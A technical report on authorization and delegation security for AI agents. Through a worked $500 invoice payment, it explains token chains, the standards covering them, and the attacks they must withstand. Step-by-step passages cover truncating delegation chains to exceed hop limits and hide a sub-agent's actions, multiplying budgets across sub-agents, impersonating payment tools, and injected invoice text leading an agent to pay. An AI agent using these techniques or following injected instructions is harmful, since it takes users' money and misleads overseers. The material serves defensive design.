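Unlike a macaroon, an AAT chain gives the recipient complete copies of all the parent tokens. Neil Madden objected to this on the IETF's OAuth mailing list in June 2026, asking what would stop an agent at the end of the chain from replaying a parent token. Niki Niyikiza replied that parents stay valid by design, because an orchestrating agent often creates several children and continues working itself. A copied parent cannot be used without its holder's private key.

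That answer is sound if the agents keep separate keys. But if Ana's sub-agent is only another process inside the assistant's software, both may have access to the same key, which would let the sub-agent use the assistant's token at any time. The March draft required a different key wherever a chain passed from planning to using tools. The June version only recommends this, so a reviewer has to ask where each agent's key is stored.

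### Narrowing through the issuer

Ana's system narrows tokens through token exchange at the authorisation server. No agent can widen a token by itself, but every hand-over goes through the server, and the payment tool receives only the resulting token. Ana's JWTs name the earlier agents in the `act` field, but a standard JWT doesn't include earlier scopes, so the tool can't compare them with the current one. If the server sets the new token's scope from a list of each agent's general permissions and ignores the token it received, the sub-agent could get more authority than the assistant had.

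*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026) closes that gap by forbidding the server to grant a capability that the parent token lacks. The server also records the parent's identifier in the new token and adds each agent to a list. It must reduce something at every exchange, but that can be the token's lifetime, so a server could comply by taking one second off the expiry time and leaving every permission in place. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a field with a verifiable record of each delegation, which would give the payment tool more to check.

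| Construction | Who can narrow a token | What the payment tool needs | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed JWT with token exchange | The server, online | The server's public key | The server, at every hand-over |
| Macaroon | Any holder, offline | The secret key, or a service that has it | The server and everyone with the secret key |
| Biscuit | Any holder, offline | The server's public key and a Datalog engine | The server, for the first block |
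| AAT | The holder of the token's key, offline | The server's public key and code to compare scopes | The server, for the first token; each agent, to guard its key |

All four also need an honest payment tool. For Ana, token exchange is good enough, because the assistant is already online and one server handles every request. Offline narrowing is more useful when agents in several companies delegate to one another many times a minute, because they don't have to wait for a server that may be down. Niyikiza's subset check is the least proven part of the AAT design. The draft describes the check as novel, and formal verification of its comparison rules was still in progress in June.

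### Dropping the last hops

HDP works differently because its hops record what agents did and don't narrow anything. Let r be the root signature and hᵢ the i-th hop together with its signature. The issuer signs hop n as follows:

sₙ = Sign(issuer's key, [r, h₁, …, hₙ₋₁, hop n without its signature])

Each signature covers the hops before it but not those after it. Removing a hop from the middle leaves a gap in the numbering and makes every later signature fail. But if someone removes the last hop, no remaining signature covers it, so the shorter chain is still valid.

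The original HDP paper claimed that removing any hop would make verification fail. A revised specification dated 6 October, *Human Delegation Provenance Protocol (HDP)* (Dalugoda, 2026), acknowledges that the checks do not detect when hops are removed from the end of the chain.

Truncation also evades the hop limit. Suppose Ana's token allows two hops, which the assistant and the sub-agent have used, and the sub-agent wants to bring in a helper:

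1. The sub-agent deletes its own hop, leaving a valid chain with one hop.
2. It submits the helper's hop for signing as number two.
3. An issuer that keeps no record of earlier chains signs it.
4. The verifier counts two hops and accepts the chain, though three agents took part.

The sub-agent could also hand the task to the helper without recording a hop. Either way, the scope stays the same, because every agent in an HDP chain works under Ana's full original scope. The sub-agent gains a deeper chain than Ana allowed and leaves a name out of the record.

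Dalugoda proposes comparing the last hop's name with the agent presenting the token. This catches a stranger with an old copy, but not the assistant deleting the sub-agent's hop to hide what the sub-agent did, since the assistant's name is then correctly last. A stronger defence is for the issuer to store the latest version of each chain and refuse to extend an older one. That blocks step 3 above, but requires the issuer to keep a record for every live token. A signed receipt from whoever received the full chain would also expose a shorter copy later.

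The October draft takes HDP out of access control by forbidding services from using HDP tokens to grant or refuse requests. It also drops the expiry, session and replay checks that ran before an action in earlier versions. The reference software still followed the previous draft when Dalugoda published this one, so a team that installs the software may get checks that the specification no longer allows. HDP now belongs under "detects" in Ana's matrix.

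Dalugoda and Niyikiza also disagree about depth limits. Dalugoda argues that a limit on delegation can't stop an agent from sharing its credential and only leads it to hide the sharing, so HDP's limit now applies just to the length of the record. Niyikiza keeps a limit on delegation itself, because each extra agent is one more party that has to behave, but warns that too low a limit pushes agents to reuse broad tokens directly. Dalugoda's argument is the better one for Ana, because a token that permits only one payment to one account protects her money from a dishonest sub-agent, and a cap of two hops would not.

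### Three sub-agents and a $5 budget

The subset rule compares a child's authority with its parent's but not with its siblings'. Suppose Ana gives her assistant $5 to spend on research, and it creates three sub-agents, each with a $5 ceiling. Each sub-agent obeys the rule because its ceiling is no higher than the assistant's, but together they can spend $15.

AIP works this way by design. Prakash defines a budget as a ceiling for each token, not a running balance. The verifier checks that the stated budget isn't negative but doesn't track spending, which Prakash leaves to the software running the agents. Even the $15 figure assumes that each sub-agent stops at its own ceiling. A sub-agent that made several $5 purchases with the same token would pass the verifier's budget check each time.

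The problem grows with the depth of the chain. AIP's default depth limit is three. If every agent creates three more until the chain reaches that limit, the tree has 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 tokens. If each token has a $5 ceiling, the ceilings add up to $200.

The assistant could divide the money in advance, for example $2, $2 and $1. This needs no shared record, but money left over from one sub-agent can't go to another that runs short. It also relies on an honest assistant, because a tool that receives one chain can't check how many others exist.

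A running total is more reliable. The payment software keeps one record for Ana's approval and puts a hold on the money before each purchase:

```
reserve(approval, amount):
    in one indivisible step:
        if spent + held + amount > limit: refuse
        held = held + amount

after the receipt arrives:
    in one indivisible step:
        held  = held - amount
        spent = spent + amount
```

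If all three sub-agents try to spend $2 each, the first two succeed and the software refuses the third because only $1 is left. If a purchase clearly fails, the software releases the hold on that money. If nobody knows whether it failed, the hold has to stay until someone finds out.

The record must be tied to the approval, not the token, and designers do get this wrong. Cruz's profile lets a token carry a limit such as 50 requests an hour, but counts requests separately for each token. Three sub-agents with their own tokens could therefore make 150 requests an hour. A single agent could make even more with short-lived tokens. If each token lasts ten minutes and the server keeps issuing new ones with the same limit, the agent can use six tokens an hour and make 300 requests. Short lifetimes therefore weaken the limit, although they help against theft.

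A shared total also needs a shared record, which removes part of the benefit of offline tokens. Agents can still narrow a Biscuit or an AAT offline, but whoever keeps the record must be online to track spending. For Ana's $500 payment, the record of used approvals that prevents replay already serves as the shared record, with a limit of one payment.

Different kinds of permission can also combine to allow something that neither allows alone. One sub-agent might be allowed to read Ana's mailbox and another to email strangers. Neither can leak her mail alone, but together they can if they can pass text to each other. A running total of money doesn't prevent this. The server would need to avoid granting both permissions within one task, or check what the agents have already done, as in Muruaga's session-based design.

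### Asking for more permission

An agent that can't widen its token may ask for a broader one, which MCP allows after a request is refused for lack of scope. This is useful when Ana wants the agent to do more, but her approval creates a new root token, so the subset rule has no parent token to compare it with.

A2A has a similar step, in which an agent pauses a task until someone supplies further authorisation. Lotfi and colleagues list "Auth Scope Amplification" at this step as one of their eleven flaws and classify it as elevation of privilege. The experts who reviewed their candidate flaws kept this one and rejected four others as false positives. The paper's formal models cover three of the eleven flaws but not this one, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the main findings.

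Their account of a related flaw, the loss of identity over several hops, shows how an attacker could use the same step. Suppose another company runs Ana's payments sub-agent and the sub-agent passes part of the work to a third agent:

1. The third agent pauses and asks for authorisation.
2. The request goes back up the chain without naming the agent that made it or the person it acts for.
3. Ana's assistant shows her the request, which seems to come from the assistant itself.
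4. She obtains a credential from her bank or some other provider, which also can't tell who will use it.
5. The credential travels back down through the sub-agent, which can keep a copy.

If the request is for `payments:write` when the task needs only one $500 payment, none of those five steps shows Ana's original limit again. The protocol also allows any number of pauses, so an agent could gradually collect several modest permissions during one task.

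Lotfi and colleagues propose addressing the identity flaw with a signed record of who started the task and which agents it has passed through. They would also restrict each new credential to one recipient and that recipient's key. Ana would then know who is asking, and the sub-agent could not use its copy, but neither measure would limit how much an agent can ask for. Her authorisation server could keep a maximum for each task and refuse requests above it. When the server asks for her approval, its page should show the new permission next to those she has already granted, because the fourth small request looks harmless by itself.

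### When the original grant is too broad

Every step in a chain can obey the subset rule and still leave an agent with far too much authority, as would happen if Ana's first token granted `payments:write`. Niyikiza acknowledges that AATs cannot detect an issuer that grants too much. A dishonest agent in the middle of the chain can also narrow a token to suit itself. If it had permission to pay any of Ana's 20 suppliers, it could pass on permission to pay only the one it has an arrangement with.

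Some scopes are broad because their format is imprecise. HDP lists tools and resources separately, without recording which tool may be used on which resource. Suppose Ana lets an agent read her savings account and pay from her current account. The record lists both tools and both accounts, so it could also be read as letting the agent pay from her savings. Dalugoda says applications should not infer which tool goes with which resource, and plans to replace the lists with a map from each resource to its permitted actions.

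Free text is worse, because software can't reliably work out which calls a sentence permits. "Pay this invoice" might become "pay Northside Paper" in the assistant's instructions and "settle the Northside Paper account" in the sub-agent's. If Ana owes the same supplier another $1,200, the last version covers $1,700. Each rewording is reasonable, and software can't run a subset check on any of them. HDP keeps Ana's request next to each agent's summary of its task, so an auditor can later find where the meaning changed, provided the agents summarise honestly. Preventing the payment requires a strict scope like the one in Ana's token.

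Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, doubt that anyone can list an agent's permitted actions in advance, because agents come up with actions nobody foresaw. They would instead limit the resources an agent may touch, for example letting it edit proposals but not budgets, and store every delegation in a central graph. Because the system checks the graph at each request, it can take account of a change of plan or a withdrawn permission, whereas a token can't reflect changes made after it was issued. This approach seems right for open-ended work such as research. It suits payments less well, because Ana knows exactly which action she wants, and permission to use her current account would be much broader than permission to make one transfer from it.

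Her row for scope inflation might read:

| Attack | Mitigation | Evidence for the mitigation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope inflation | Prevents: at each exchange, the server refuses any token that permits more, or lasts longer, than its parent. The tool compares every argument with the token's scope. One record per approval limits the total, however many tokens the agents hold. Extra permissions need Ana's approval on the server's own page, up to a maximum for the task. Detects: the server logs each new token with its parent's identifier. | The subset rule guarantees that no token in a chain exceeds the first, if the server's comparison is correct. No tests yet of Ana's server, including its handling of missing fields. | Ana can approve too much, at the start or when an agent asks for more. Harmless permissions can be harmful in combination. Assumes that every payment route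 uses the same record (the tool's operator) and that the two agents can't use each other's keys (the assistant's developer). |

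## Impersonation: passing as another principal, agent or tool

A token can be genuine, unused and no broader than it should be while someone in the transaction isn't who the others think they are. In Ana's payment, an attacker could pose as Ana, as one of her agents or as the payment tool:

| The attacker poses as | The party it deceives | What the attacker gains |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | The authorisation server | An approval in her name |
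| The payments sub-agent | The assistant or the authorisation server | A token and the details of the task |
| The payment tool | The sub-agent | The token, the payment details and a chance to send a false receipt |

The attacker who doctored the invoice also posed as Northside Paper, but did so in the document's text rather than with a credential, so the attack stays in the matrix's misuse row.

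### Impersonation that OAuth permits

Impersonation usually means an attack, but OAuth also uses the word for a permitted arrangement. RFC 8693, the IETF's 2020 standard for token exchange, describes two ways for one party to act for another. Under *impersonation*, the agent gets the user's rights within some defined context and can't be told apart from the user there. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity and the token shows that it is acting for the user.

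Here are the two versions of Ana's token, without the scope and identifier, which would be the same in both. The first permits impersonation:

```json
{
  "iss": "ana-authorisation-server",
  "sub": "ana",
  "aud": "payment-tool",
  "exp": 1796637900
}
```

The second records a delegation:

```json
{
  "iss": "ana-authorisation-server",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "payments-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-agent" }
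  },
  "aud": "payment-tool",
  "exp": 1796637900
}
```

The request's `subject_token` shows whose authority the agent wants to use, and the optional `actor_token` shows who the agent is. In the standard's examples, a request with only a `subject_token` leads to impersonation, and a request with both tokens leads to delegation. A developer who leaves out the `actor_token` may therefore get impersonation without choosing it.

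With the first version, the payment tool's log records Ana as the payer. If the sub-agent misbehaves, the tool can't block it without blocking Ana, and she can't use the log to show that she didn't make the payment. The main reason to allow impersonation is that older services that don't support agents will accept the token unchanged. Ana's payment tool is new, so her server should issue only the second version. Otherwise, ordinary payments would count as successful impersonation under the matrix's test, which is that one party accepts another as someone they are not.

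RFC 8693 limits access decisions to a delegation token's top-level claims and the current agent, and treats earlier agents in the chain as information only. Ana's payment tool may refuse the sub-agent, but it isn't supposed to refuse a payment because of the assistant earlier in the chain. If Ana's operator wants to block payments on that basis, the authorisation server should apply the rule during the token exchange. The standard's `may_act` field names a party that is allowed to become the acting agent. If Ana's first token names the assistant in this field, the server can refuse an exchange requested by any other agent.

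### Losing track of Ana between companies

Token exchange preserves Ana's identity because one authorisation server handles every hand-over. A2A has no equivalent. Its specification leaves identity to the connection between two agents and keeps it out of the messages, so each agent can identify only the one that called it. This is the cause of the flaw that Lotfi and colleagues call multi-hop identity loss. If another company ran Ana's sub-agent, it would happen like this:

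1. Ana signs in to her assistant, which knows who she is.
2. The assistant passes the task to the sub-agent and authenticates with its own credentials. The sub-agent can verify the assistant but not that the task came from Ana.
3. The sub-agent passes part of the task to a third agent, which can verify only the sub-agent.
4. The third agent asks for authorisation, and Ana sees what looks like a request from her assistant. The sub-agent can copy the credential she sends back.

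Ana mistakes one agent's request for another's even though every connection is properly authenticated and no agent has to give a false name. The flaw also undermines A2A's own requirement that agents protect credentials in transit, because nobody can ensure that a credential reaches only the agent that needs it if the protocol never identifies that agent.

Lotfi and colleagues propose a fix that would require any request for authorisation to include a signed record, which could be a token from OAuth's token exchange. They want the protocol itself to require this record and to tie each credential to one agent's key, because every participant has to enforce both rules. In their formal model of A2A, the attack was possible despite the existing protections, but adding the signed record prevented it. They reported the flaw to A2A's maintainers, whose steering committee has responded and is working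 with them on the specification.

A dishonest sub-agent could still leave the third agent out of the record and ask for the credential in its own name. That would be much less harmful, because Ana would see which company was asking and the credential would work only with that company's key. The record also reveals Ana's identity to every company in the chain, which her server could avoid by giving each company a different pseudonym for her.

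### Tying an approval to Ana's face

The signed record traces a task back to Ana's account, but somebody else may be using that account. Benjamin and colleagues try to tie each delegation to Ana in person. Their system, BIND, uses a technique called *fuzzy commitment*, which hides a message so that only a close match to some biometric data can recover it. It takes five steps:

1. Ana's device encrypts the agent's identity and scope with the public key of a token service.
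2. It passes the result through an error-correcting code, which adds redundant bits so that a decoder can repair a limited number of errors. Call the output A.
3. It takes a new picture of Ana's face, converts it to a string of bits, b′, and combines the two strings to make S = b′ ⊕ A. The symbol ⊕ means comparing two strings bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ.
4. The agent presents S to an identity service, which stores the bits b from when Ana enrolled. The service computes b ⊕ S.
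5. A decoder repairs the errors, and the token service decrypts the agent's identity and scope and issues ordinary credentials.

The fourth step works because

b ⊕ S = A ⊕ (b ⊕ b′)

and the part in brackets has a 1 only where the two readings of Ana's face differ. Two pictures of the same person differ in few enough places for the decoder to recover A. A stranger's face differs in too many, so the decoder fails. A hash in the delegation token lets the service confirm that it has recovered the right data.

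In the best configuration, the system accepted 96% of genuine matches on a standard set of face images and no false ones. About one in 25 of Ana's real approvals would fail, and she would have to try again. The assistant also can't delegate without her, which is a more serious inconvenience. If it creates a sub-agent in the middle of a task, that agent has to go back to Ana for a new token. Benjamin and colleagues suggest requiring her approval only for critical tasks, and if the assistant's plan is set in advance, it can request all the tokens at once.

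BIND adds evidence that someone with Ana's face took part in the approval, but it is weaker as proof that the identity service didn't forge it. Making a token requires only Ana's face data, which the service already has, and public keys, so the service could create an approval she never gave. An HMAC has the same weakness. The basic design also stores the face data unencrypted, although the service can add protection for it.

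A *passkey* avoids both problems. Ana's phone keeps a private key, unlocks it when it recognises her face, and signs a challenge from the authorisation server, which has only the public key. Someone who knows the phone's PIN can usually unlock the key without her. BIND prevents this, but the passkey still seems the better choice for a $500 payment.

### What identifies an agent

The `act` field is meaningful only if the authorisation server can identify the agent requesting a token. The server could identify the agent by the process that runs it, the instructions that shape its behaviour or the organisation that publishes it.

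SPIFFE is a set of standards for identifying running programs, which it calls *workloads*. A small service on each machine checks facts about a program, such as its user account or the software image it started from, then gives it a short-lived certificate or JWT containing its name. Prakash says that Uber, Stripe and Netflix use SPIFFE in production, and that it provides stronger guarantees than AIP for fixed infrastructure because it can check the hardware and replaces certificates automatically. Prakash argues that issuing certificates takes too long for short-lived agents, but a sub-agent that runs for ten minutes can probably wait a second or two for its certificate.

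SPIFFE shows where a program is running and how it started. It doesn't normally check the agent's prompt, and two agents in one process share an identity. If Ana's assistant and sub-agent run in the same process, the server can't use SPIFFE to tell which of them sent a request.

*Secure Intent Protocol* (Goswami, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, proposes Agentic JWT, which identifies an agent by a hash of its name, system prompt (the standing instructions from its developer), tools and model settings. The developer registers the agent with the authorisation server, which computes and stores the hash. Whenever the agent requests a token, a library in its own software recomputes the hash and sends it, and the server refuses the request if the two hashes differ.

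Checking a hash of the agent's code helps an honest company notice that the agent it is running isn't the one it reviewed. It does much less against an impostor, because the hash isn't secret. Anyone with a copy of the code can compute it, and anyone who sees one of the agent's tokens can read it there. The server can't observe what is running on the client, so an attacker's software can send the right hash. Goswami lists an agent copied from stolen code as the first threat and names checking the hash as one of two defences, though the copy's hash would match. The other defence is to check that the library is authentic, but the library is on the attacker's machine.

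The draft has two better defences against impersonation. The software needs a separate credential before it can request a token, and the token identifies a public key that the agent registered. The draft recommends that tools ask for proof that the caller holds the matching private key, but its list of checks marks this step as optional, so a reviewer should confirm that the payment tool requires it.

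By default, the hash includes only each tool's name, description and parameters, so someone could change the code behind the payment function without changing the hash. Developers can choose to include the code, but they must then register the agent again after every change to its logic. The hash never includes text that the agent reads while working, so the doctored invoice wouldn't change it.

An A2A agent can sign its Agent Card. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has changed it since, provided the client got the publisher's key from a source it already trusts. If the client follows a link in the card to find the key, an attacker can sign a false card and link to their own key. The signature doesn't show that the agent has the skills the card lists or that the program answering at the listed address is the one the publisher intended.

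| Method | A successful check shows | An impostor needs | After a legitimate change to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE | An approved program is running on an approved machine | Control of that program or machine | Nothing breaks, and nobody has to review the change |
| Agentic JWT's hash | The client sent the registered hash | A copy of the hash and the credential for requesting tokens | The agent gets no new tokens until its developer registers it again |
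| Signed Agent Card | A known publisher signed this description | The publisher's key, or a client that trusts any key | Nothing breaks unless the card's contents also change |

Developers change prompts often, so the last column matters in practice. Suppose a company runs ten copies of Ana's assistant and updates them one at a time with a clearer instruction about invoices. Under Agentic JWT, the updated copies can't get tokens until the company registers the new prompt. Once it does, the copies not yet updated stop working, because the server checks only the latest registration. Accepting both versions for an hour would prevent this, but the draft lets the server keep old registrations only as an audit record.

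Each failed request also produces an error that Goswami calls critical because it may indicate tampering. Staff who see the error during every update will probably learn to ignore it. A company could have its release software register each new prompt automatically, as the draft suggests, but then anyone who gained control of that software could register a malicious prompt.

For Ana's two agents, separating identity from configuration is better. Each agent should have its own key, with SPIFFE or something similar controlling which process can use it. The server can record the hash of the prompt next to every token it issues. An unexpected change in the hash would trigger a review without stopping payments, and investigators could later see which version of the agent was running.

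### A hijacked identity document

Keys raise their own question, which is how the payment tool learns that a key belongs to a particular agent. In AIP, a long-lived agent publishes its public keys in an identity document on its operator's website and signs the document itself. Whether that signature reveals a hijacked website, as Prakash claims, depends on what the attacker changes and what the verifier already knows:

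| The attacker changes | A verifier that has never seen the agent | A verifier that remembers the old key |
|---|---|---|
| Only other details, such as how far the agent may delegate | Rejects the document because the signature fails | Rejects it |
| The public key and the signature | Accepts the document | Can reject it, but may mistake it for a routine key change |

The signature on an identity document shows only that whoever wrote the document has the private key matching the public key inside it. It would catch a change to other details that left the old key in place, but an attacker who controls the website would probably replace the key too. None of the six kinds of attack in AIP's security tests replaced an identity document. The closest test checked a token against an unrelated key, whereas a verifier that had accepted the attacker's document would check the attacker's tokens against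 the matching key.

Remembering the old key helps only if the verifier can tell a hijack from a routine key change. AIP lets an operator list two keys with overlapping dates while replacing one with the other, and an attacker could copy that pattern. The verifier should accept a new key only if the old one has signed it. This rule stops the attacker, but an operator that has lost its old key would have to contact every verifier some other way.

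A verifier meeting an agent for the first time needs outside evidence of the agent's identity. A company that runs Ana's sub-agent could hand over a hash of its key when it signs the contract. For companies with no earlier relationship, a public log that nobody can edit would at least let the real operator notice if someone published a different key.

The consequences can go beyond one agent, because an AIP verifier also uses an identity document to find the key of whoever signed the original authorisation. If an attacker hijacked the website of Ana's authorisation server, a payment tool that had not encountered the server before would accept any approval the attacker wrote. Ana's payment tool avoids this by storing the server's key in advance.

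### Two tools with the same name

Ana's agents also need to verify that they are calling the right tool. MCP clients find tools by name and description, and two servers can offer tools with the same name. Anbiaee and colleagues tested what happens when one of those servers belongs to an attacker.

Their test system was a client connected to two MCP servers. One represented a payment provider approved by a bank. The other belonged to the attacker and offered a payment tool with the same name, which returned a convincing "approved" message and left a marker to show it had run. The attacker could get a server listed alongside legitimate ones, but couldn't break into machines, break cryptography or intercept traffic. The client ran the same payment task 100 times under each condition, and the testers counted how often it called the attacker's tool.

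They tried two rules for choosing between the tools. Under *first match*, the client picks the first server in its list that offers the tool. Under *best match*, it scores each tool's description against the task, as an agent might.

| How the client found the servers | Rule | Condition | Calls to the attacker's tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | First match | Real provider listed first | 0 of 100 |
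| Fixed list | First match | Attacker listed first | 100 of 100 |
| Directory of files | First match | File names put the real provider first | 0 of 100 |
| Directory of files | First match | File names put the attacker first | 100 of 100 |
| Directory of files | Best match | Real provider's description sounds more trustworthy | 0 of 100 |
| Directory of files | Best match | Attacker's description sounds more trustworthy | 100 of 100 |
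| Directory of files | Best match, ties broken at random | Attacker copies the real description | 52 of 100 |

Anbiaee and colleagues set out to show that the wrong tool can run at all when the right one is available, and one case is enough for that. The figures don't estimate how often such attacks succeed in real use. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time, so each result of 0 or 100 amounts to a single observation, and the 52 is what coin tosses would be expected to give. The last row is the most useful for a reviewer, because it shows that a better scoring rule can't solve the problem when the attacker copies everything the client looks at.

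If Ana's sub-agent called the attacker's tool, her token's strict scope and its tie to the sub-agent's key would protect her money. The attacker would still learn whom she pays and how much, and could falsely report that the payment had succeeded, which Ana would discover only when Northside Paper complained.

Anbiaee and colleagues propose using certificates or signatures to tie each tool to its provider, but leave the details to future work. Meanwhile, Ana's developers can write the payment server's address into the sub-agent's code, so that the model can choose whether to pay but not which server receives the request. The encrypted connection then verifies that the server at that address has a valid certificate for it. This doesn't work for an assistant meant to discover new tools by itself, which is a good reason to keep payments out of that process. The experiments also predate the July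 2026 version of MCP, so a reviewer should add a second tool with the same name to Ana's test system and see which one the current client calls.

### Agents that claim skills they don't have

A2A has a similar problem when an assistant looks for another agent to help with a task. An Agent Card lists the agent's skills by identifier, name, description and tags, and the publisher writes all of them. Lotfi and colleagues describe an agent that gives its real name, signs its card properly and claims a skill it lacks:

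1. The agent publishes a card that offers, say, invoice checking for small businesses.
2. Ana's assistant finds the card, picks the agent for that skill and authenticates to it.
3. The assistant sends the invoice and Ana's account details.
4. The agent keeps the data and returns an invented result, such as confirmation that the account number belongs to Northside Paper.
5. The assistant uses that result in the next step, and nothing in the protocol reports an error.

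The agent's claim led the assistant to trust the agent as something it isn't. This has the same effect as pretending to be someone else, although the agent hasn't strictly done that. Ana's test for impersonation should therefore cover any party that another accepts as "someone or something" it is not.

Lotfi and colleagues propose that an independent organisation should attest to an agent's skills. Its signed statement would name the skill, the agent, the agent's key and the statement's start and expiry dates. Before handing over a sensitive task, the assistant would have to check the statement with a key from its own list of trusted organisations. As Lotfi and colleagues acknowledge, an attestation that someone examined the agent at some point can't show what the agent does with Ana's invoice today.

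The scheme also needs organisations that are willing to test agents and accept some responsibility for the results, and a technical specification can't create them. Until they exist, Ana's assistant should choose helpers for financial tasks from a short list that a person has approved, and send each helper as little information as possible. For example, an agent that checks account numbers needs the supplier's name and account number, but not Ana's.

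### Where the standards stand

No single standard yet covers all of agent identity. The main public effort in the United States began on 5 February 2026 with the NCCoE's concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents, and invited comments until 2 April. In an August post that drew on those comments, NIST argued that many of the problems are decades old and that developers should build on established standards. The second post in NIST's series on the subject, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), followed on 27 October. Its tenets can guide engineers, but they aren't a specification that a product can conform to.

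The law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* notes that the proposed project considers MCP, OAuth, SPIFFE and several other standards, but not access for external agents from untrusted sources, which later stages may address. The project is directly relevant to Ana if one company runs both of her agents, but it leaves out the harder case, in which her assistant meets a stranger's agent through a published card.

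AIMS, an IETF draft by Pieter Kasselman and colleagues, combines SPIFFE, OAuth and WIMSE, the IETF's work on workload identity. It proposes no new kind of token, so an organisation that already uses those standards could adopt it gradually. Prakash noted in March 2026 that its section on authorisation still read "TODO Security". A separate WIMSE draft ties an agent's identity to its owner's, which Prakash says handles two parties but not a longer chain.

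Two unrelated proposals share the name AAuth, which can confuse a reviewer who sees it in a design document:

- Jonathan Rosenberg and Pat White's version extends OAuth to people who reach an agent by phone or text message and so can't sign in through a browser. The agent collects personal details in conversation and uses them to get a token. One of the draft's main concerns is that a model might invent a detail and get a token for the wrong person.
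- Dick Hardt, who edited the OAuth 2.0 standard, proposes giving each agent its own key and having it sign its requests. A service could then recognise an agent that had never registered with it.

Hardt's version is more relevant to Ana because it addresses agents from different companies. Rosenberg and White's would matter if she approved payments by phone. Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, and drafts expire after six months unless their authors renew them. Goswami's draft expires on 29 December 2026. A design that depends on one of these drafts should name the exact version, and its developers should be ready to replace the draft.

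Ana's system can manage without any of them. One authorisation server knows both of her agents, token exchange already records who acts for whom, and the payment tool has a fixed address. Her row for impersonation might read:

| Attack | Mitigation | Evidence for the mitigation | Residual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impersonation | Prevents: Ana approves with a passkey on the server's own page. The server issues only delegation tokens, and names an agent in one only after that agent proves it has its registered key. The sub-agent's code fixes the address of the payment tool. Detects: the server records the hash of each agent's prompt with every token; the assistant checks with the bank that the payment went through. | Anbiaee and colleagues showed that a tool's name and description can't identify its provider, which supports fixing the address. No tests yet of Ana's own client with a second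 tool of the same name. | Someone who can unlock Ana's phone can approve as her. An intruder on an agent's machine can use its key. A changed prompt doesn't stop a payment. Assumes that one company runs both agents (the assistant's developer must say if this changes) and that the two agents have separate keys (the same developer). |

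## Misuse of a valid credential

Dantuluri and Sundi define misuse of a valid credential as "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." For the four rows filled in so far, the payment tool or the authorisation server can check whether the server issued the token, whether anyone has already used it, whether it permits the request, and whether the caller has the right key. A matrix with only those rows misses this threat, even though it has a defence for every field in the token, because no field records what Ana wanted. A payment to the account in the doctored invoice passes every check once she approves it.

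### A compiler and a billing file

The term *confused deputy* comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which describes a fault at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates code, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its home directory, so the engineers gave it permission to write there. That directory also held the billing records. When a customer named the billing file for the debugging output, the compiler overwrote the records.

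The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did. The compiler had some authority from the customer and some from its own permission, and it couldn't specify which it was using for a given write. Checking file names would not have solved this, because customers had good reasons to write to other directories and the billing file wasn't the only sensitive one. Hardy's solution was a *capability*, a reference that identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. Customers would have to give the compiler a capability for the output file, and those with no right to the billing file wouldn't have a capability for it.

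Surapani and colleagues trace the same fault through an agent that reads invoices:

1. A user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
2. One message contains text asking for a payment.
3. The assistant passes this request to a finance sub-agent, but not the limit that the task was read-only.
4. The payment tool receives a valid credential and pays.

The tool can authenticate the caller but can't detect that an email prompted the payment. Tymshare's customer had to use the one parameter that accepted a file name, whereas someone attacking an agent can use any text the agent reads.

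Attenuation would have stopped that payment, because a read-only token can't be used to pay anyone. Ana's case is harder because she did ask for a payment. The nearest thing to Hardy's capability would be a list of saved suppliers, each with a fixed bank account. An invoice could then identify Northside Paper but not supply an account number. Zhou and Zhang similarly distinguish evidence from authority. A trusted directory can show which address belongs to an approved recipient, but a request in a document to copy in someone else is a request for new authority. *ToolFence* (2026), a system that checks agents' tool calls, applies this distinction to individual arguments. Reading a file and calling a payment tool may both be legitimate steps, so it also checks whether the user's request authorised the values in the call.

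### Assume the model is hijacked

Dantuluri and Sundi ask whether an agent stays within its delegated authority even when an attacker controls the model's output. They also require that the agent can't use a stolen credential from another machine and that it leaves a record investigators can trace. This *untrusted-model standard* makes sense because models vary widely in how well they resist attacks. Kodathala tried eight attack scenarios on 15 models. Among the models that completed the test, refusal rates ranged from 38% to 100%, and the most expensive one refused only half the attacks.

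Controls outside the model can do much better. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) reports on a public contest with a $5,000 bounty. Attackers manipulated the model successfully 74.6% of the time under a permissive policy, but a comparable group failed in all 879 attempts under a restrictive one. A policy can block attacks most easily when the attacker wants something the agent never needs to do. Fraudulent payments by a payments agent are harder to block because the agent has to be able to pay.

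Suppose an attacker fully controls Ana's sub-agent. The damage depends on what its token permits:

| The token permits | The worst the sub-agent can do before 10:05 |
|---|---|
| Any payment (`payments:write`) | Empty Ana's account |
| One payment of up to $500 to anyone | Pay the attacker $500 |
| One payment of up to $500 to any of Ana's 20 suppliers | Pay the wrong supplier |
| One payment of $500 to Northside Paper's account | Pay at the wrong moment, or not pay and report that it did |

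All four tokens meet the standard's limit on authority, because the sub-agent never exceeds the authority it received. The standard guarantees a limit on the harm, but whoever writes the scope sets that limit. In simulations, Dantuluri and Sundi's broker left a compromised sub-agent with an average of 1.5 out of 8,100 possible actions, but even one remaining action can do harm. The standard also offers no protection once Ana has approved the wrong account.

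Narrow scopes can also get lost between systems. Zhou and Zhang describe a user who allows an agent to send one summary to one person. The written policy is correct, but the system turns it into a general credential for sending mail. The mail service validates that credential correctly but cannot recover the missing limits.

### Where the designers draw the line

Dalugoda acknowledges this limit in HDP. An auditor can spot an action with no recorded hop. But injected text might lead a legitimate agent to record a genuine hop with a misleading summary of its action, and the protocol can't detect that the summary is misleading. Ana's auditor could then find a correctly signed record that reads "paid Northside Paper's invoice" for a payment to someone else.

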